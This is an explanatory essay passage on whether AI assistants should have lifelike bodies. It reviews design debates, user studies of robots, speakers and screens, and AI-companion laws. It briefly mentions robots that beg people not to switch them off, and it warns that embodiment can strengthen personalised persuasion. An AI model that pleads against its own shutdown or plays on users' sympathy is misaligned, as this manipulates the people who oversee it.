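Shneiderman returned to the subject in 2023 in *On AI Anthropomorphism*, a published exchange with Michael Muller of IBM Research. He objected even to chatbots that write "I", arguing that human-like design hides that a company built the system and is responsible for it. He has long pointed to human-like bank machines and on-screen helpers that customers rejected. Muller thought a choice between person and tool was too narrow and wanted designers to explore the forms in between, of which a lamp with eyes is one example.

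Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, worries mainly about how assistants behave. In his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he argued that companies would soon be able to build AI that seems conscious without being so, and that some users would campaign for its rights. He wants assistants to be useful and companionable but never to claim feelings or appeal to people's sympathy by seeming to suffer. This would rule out the begging robots in the switching-off experiments. It is less clear whether it would rule out Apple's research lamp, which hangs its head. The lamp doesn't claim to feel anything, but people see sadness in the movement. If Suleyman's rule is justified, it should cover gestures as well as words.

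### Movement that people can read

The best argument for lifelike design is that it can show people what a device is responding to and what it is about to do. Someone using a smart speaker can't tell whom it heard, or what it will do next, until it speaks. A robotic lamp that turns toward a notebook before swinging its arm across the table gives the person next to it time to move their cup. People already know how to follow a gaze, so they don't have to learn a new code of lights and beeps.

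*Comparing Social Robot, Screen and Voice Interfaces for Smart-Home Control* (Luria, Hoffman and Zuckerman, 2017) compares a moving robot with three more ordinary ways of controlling a smart home. The robot, Vyo, looks like a microscope. Its designers wanted it to shift between being a social character and a tool (Luria, Hoffman and colleagues, *Designing Vyo, a Robotic Smart Home Assistant*). The user turns on the heating by putting a small physical icon on Vyo's turntable, and raises the temperature by sliding the icon. Vyo responds with gestures, and when it bows it reveals a small screen on the back of its head.

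Forty-two students copied words from a list on one wall to a whiteboard on another. Five times in each round, a knock on the door interrupted them, and they had to do a household task such as turning on the dishwasher. Each student used all four systems. A hidden operator ran the robot and the speaker, so neither could misunderstand a request.

| | Robot | Voice | Wall screen | Phone app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
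| Flow, or absorbed enjoyment (1–7) | 5.40 | 4.95 | 4.82 | 4.65 |
| Usability (1–7) | 5.30 | 5.69 | 6.22 | 6.23 |
| Words copied | 28.4 | 29.9 | 33.0 | 29.5 |
| Chose it as most enjoyable | 68% | 25% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Liked it best | 38% | 34% | 16% | 12% |
| Liked it least | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| Easiest for recalling what was on | 61% | 21% | 9% | 9% |
| Hardest for recalling what was on | 4.5% | 67% | 9.5% | 19% |

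(The published table gives 61 per cent for voice in the last row, but the text gives 67, which makes the row add up to 100.)

The robot was the most fun and the least usable, and students copied significantly fewer words with it than with the wall screen. About as many students liked it least as liked it best. Its clearest advantage was that students said it helped them remember what was switched on, though Luria and colleagues didn't check whether they remembered correctly.

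Vyo's gestures probably contributed little even to that advantage. Students credited the icons, which stayed in view on the turntable. One said, "With the robot I was holding the tangible icons, so it registered." That supports Shneiderman's case for visible objects that people move themselves, and a turntable with no robot attached might have worked as well. The robot's lifelike behavior worried some students. One thought it "can do its own thing", and another wouldn't want it controlling important things at home.

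Movement also helps only if people understand it, which they didn't always do with Reachy Mini, and a written message can be much more exact than a tilted head. The case for expressive movement is strongest for machines that have to move anyway. Lume needs to show that it is about to reach for a shirt, because somebody might be standing there. A speaker that stays on a shelf has no such movement to signal, so a neck would mostly just make it more charming.

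### Machines that look like machines

Rosalind Shinkle, who founded Tuesday Labs, says the company "deliberately didn't build a humanoid". It wanted to avoid the uncanny valley and robots that take a person's place in the home. She calls Voxel "a droid butler, not a human butler". On this view, a visibly robotic body does not mislead people about what it is, and its eyes and posture still let them follow what it is doing.

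Shinkle adds that a believable character needs all its features at about the same point between a human and a toaster, which fits the research that traces the uncanny valley to mismatched features. She also wants people to be able to guess from Voxel's body what it can do. Its grippers open and close, and people wouldn't expect them to play the piano. U1's human body will lead people to expect human abilities, which are much harder to deliver. *Botson* (Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Złotowski and colleagues in which people found a very human-like robot unsettling and trusted it less than one that looked like a machine.

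But a robotic body can make clear that an assistant is a machine while misleading people about who is controlling it. Eberhardt reports that Voxel does its chores partly by itself and partly under remote control. Someone who undresses in front of the robot might feel differently on learning that a worker was watching through its eyes. People would learn more from a light that comes on whenever a human operator takes over than from the shape of the body.

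People respond socially even to robots that look like machines. Students described a collapsing industrial arm as "dying", for example. A robotic body can also raise hopes. Students in a Cambridge study rated a social robot as less useful to them, and were more apprehensive about such robots, after an hour that included talking to the humanoid robot Pepper.

### Staying an object

People who prefer plain objects argue that an assistant with almost no body raises fewer false expectations, attracts less attachment and intrudes less. Some people do become attached to robots. When Sony stopped repairing the original Aibo robot dogs, a temple in Japan held funerals for them. A speaker is easier to replace, since few people would mourn one, and it can't follow people into private rooms.

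OKA makes a related argument for Mori. It wanted "a familiar object in the home rather than an unfamiliar machine", and people already live comfortably with lamps. But Mori has eyes that blink, and its maker sells it as a companion, so unlike a lamp it appears to take an interest in people. An ordinary lamp would probably create fewer false expectations.

The strongest objection to plain objects is that they can hide what they do. A guest who sees Voxel in the kitchen knows it is a robot and may ask what it records, but she wouldn't think to ask that about a floor lamp. Syncere's chief executive told Stanciuc that robots need data from real homes to become reliable but can't get into homes until they are reliable. Syncere gets around this by selling Lume as a light first, and will use the data to improve it. That may be a sensible way to build a robot, but the household's visitors haven't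 agreed to take part. The Lamp that remembers strangers' faces raises the same problem. Mori's design partly addresses it, since the camera disappears when the head sinks into the base, and OKA says that Mori processes the camera's images on the device.

Several students in Luria and colleagues' study were more uncomfortable with the plain speaker than with the robot. One felt that it "was always listening to me", and another called a voice that answers from an empty room "a little bit creepy". The students felt most in control with the two screens. A fluent voice also raises expectations, whatever device it comes from, and today's speakers are much more fluent than the recorded phrases those students heard.

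### The same model in different bodies

Language models let researchers put the same assistant into different bodies and compare them. In *Social Robotics for Disabled Students*, Markelius, Doğan and colleagues (2026) ran the same GPT-4-based dialogue on Pepper, a 120-centimetre-tall robot that gestures as it talks, and on an Amazon Echo Dot. Thirty-one disabled students at Cambridge used both devices to find out about lecture recordings and to talk through a personal problem, and did an equivalent task on a laptop.

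The students felt that Pepper understood their disability better than the speaker did, by about one point on a five-point scale. They also rated it as more sociable, more alive and more disturbing. Its information was no clearer, and the tasks were no easier with it. The laptop took less social effort than Pepper or the speaker for finding out about recordings.

The size of these gaps is uncertain because the figures apply to a student with none of the seven kinds of disability in the statistical model, and every participant had at least one. Based on the published numbers, Pepper's advantage in understanding for a student whose only disability was autism would be about 0.3 points when discussing a problem and zero when looking up recordings.

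The two machines also had different voices. Pepper used its own, while the Echo Dot used a computer's standard speech software, which one student found "really monotonous". In a study by Abu-raddaha and colleagues, the machine without a body had the more natural voice. Six people solved a crossword with a small 3D-printed robot that spoke in a deliberately robotic voice, and with a voice-only version of ChatGPT that sounded natural. Both ran on GPT-4o. People rated ChatGPT as more helpful, at 4.33 out of 5 against 2.83, and trusted the two equally. Half of them found the robot more fun. Six people are too few to settle much, but the machine with the better voice came out ahead in both studies, which suggests that some of the benefit attributed to a body may come from the voice.

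Other comparisons are just as mixed.

- *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared a voice alone with the same kind of system shown as a virtual human on a screen. The voice alone scored slightly higher for trust (7.5 out of 10 against 7.05) and effectiveness (8.15 against 7.2).
- In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (2025), a robot scored 25.3 and 25.7 for perceived empathy, depending on its tone, and a chatbot 24.1 and 24.8. The neutral tone did slightly better than the empathetic one in both.
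- *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) reports that a system that had given instructions online seemed about as helpful when a physical robot gave them. But people felt less sense of company (4.09 against 5.55) and less trust (4.87 against 5.74). The physical version involved handling real wires, so the task may have been harder.

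These results fit the earlier finding that people liked a machine better when it apologized but didn't rely on it more. A body often makes an assistant more engaging, but there is little sign that it improves the assistant's help. A better experiment would change only the body. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes a tool that adds or removes an animated figure while leaving a commercial assistant's voice and answers unchanged. Researchers could do the same with a robot by playing the same audio through it and through a speaker.

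### Children, older people and the months after

If novelty explains part of a lively machine's advantage, that advantage should shrink as people get used to the machine. The evidence so far doesn't clearly support this. *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025) compared a robot and a chatbot that led people through therapy exercises over time. The share of actively engaged responses rose with the robot and fell with the chatbot. People also told the robot more about their feelings and opinions, though not more plain facts. MIT Media Lab's *Hey Alexa, are you trustworthy* describes a study in which people who took a device home for a month spent more time with Jibo than with smart speakers. Breazeal, who helped develop Jibo, was the senior author of the resulting research.

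More time with a machine isn't always good for the person. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* points out that in the four-week trial, the form of the conversation affected people's emotional dependence on a chatbot but made no significant difference to their loneliness or how much they socialised with others. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) cites a longer study in which people trusted a robot more in later sessions, and health-care research in which patients followed instructions more readily from a robot than from a tablet. It warns that a body makes personalised persuasion more effective and so can magnify harm. The same effect would help a robot remind someone to take her pills or persuade her to buy a more expensive brand.

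The best test with older people is a trial of Paro, a robot seal, that Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) ran with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. For ten weeks, some residents got Paro, others got the same seal with its robotics switched off, and the rest got their usual care. The working seal held residents' attention better and got them to talk more than the switched-off one. It also did more for mood and agitation than usual care, but not reliably more than the switched-off seal, so much of the comfort may have come from having something soft to hold.

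ElliQ, a lamp-like tabletop robot for older people, has a nodding, light-up head and no face. It starts conversations and suggests walks. New York State's Office for the Aging gave it to several hundred residents and reported a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from the nodding head, the conversation or the attention that went with joining the scheme.

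Children may be easier to influence than adults. In an experiment by Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues (2018), children aged seven to nine judged which lines were the same length after hearing three small humanoid robots give their answers. When the robots were unanimously wrong, the children made more mistakes, and about three quarters of those mistakes matched the robots' answer. Adults in the same situation ignored the robots. The experiment didn't compare the robots with a plain object such as a smart speaker, so the children might have deferred to a machine of any shape.

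Children can also lose a robot friend when its maker fails. In December 2024 the company behind Moxie, a $799 robot with an animated face that helped children practise social skills, ran out of money and told parents that the robots would soon stop working. It sent a letter to help them explain this to their children. The owner of a plain speaker would hardly have needed such a letter. Any company that builds a companion for children should plan for its own closure before the first sale, for example by letting the robot run without the company's servers.

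### What the law requires

Regulators have mostly ignored what assistants look like and concentrated on whether users know they are dealing with a machine. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Someone who meets a U1 in a dim hallway might need to be told, though Voxel's owner does not. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or by exploiting their age or disability.

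Peter, West and Riemer (2025), in *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, consider disclosure necessary but not enough. CASA gives them some support, since the Stanford students knew they were using a computer and still responded to it socially. Peter, West and Riemer propose testing how human-like each system is and publishing a rating, so that lawmakers could set limits for particular uses and age groups. The idea is sensible, but the rating would be hard to construct because human-likeness depends on wording, voice, face and movement, and people respond to these differently.

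China has gone further with its interim measures on human-like AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to sustain an emotional relationship with the user. Providers must make clear that the user is dealing with AI and give a reminder to anyone who has used the service for two hours without a break. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. UBTech sells U1 only to adults, staff told Chang at the launch. The company also envisages versions that would recreate a particular person's face and voice (Mehrotra's *China's UBTech unveils eerily lifelike companion robots*, 2026), which would raise the question of how such rules apply to a physical robot.

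In the United States, the rules come from individual states. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they aren't talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Operators must also have a procedure for users who mention suicide. California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a notice when a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue.

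California's law exempts a stand-alone speaker that works as a voice assistant, as long as it doesn't keep up a relationship with the user or tend to provoke emotional responses. The cook's speaker is therefore exempt today, but an update that gave it a memory and an affectionate manner could make the law apply without changing its appearance. Mori may also fall outside the law, even though its maker sells it for companionship, because the law covers systems that people can talk to in ordinary language and Mori communicates with movements, sounds and its eyes.
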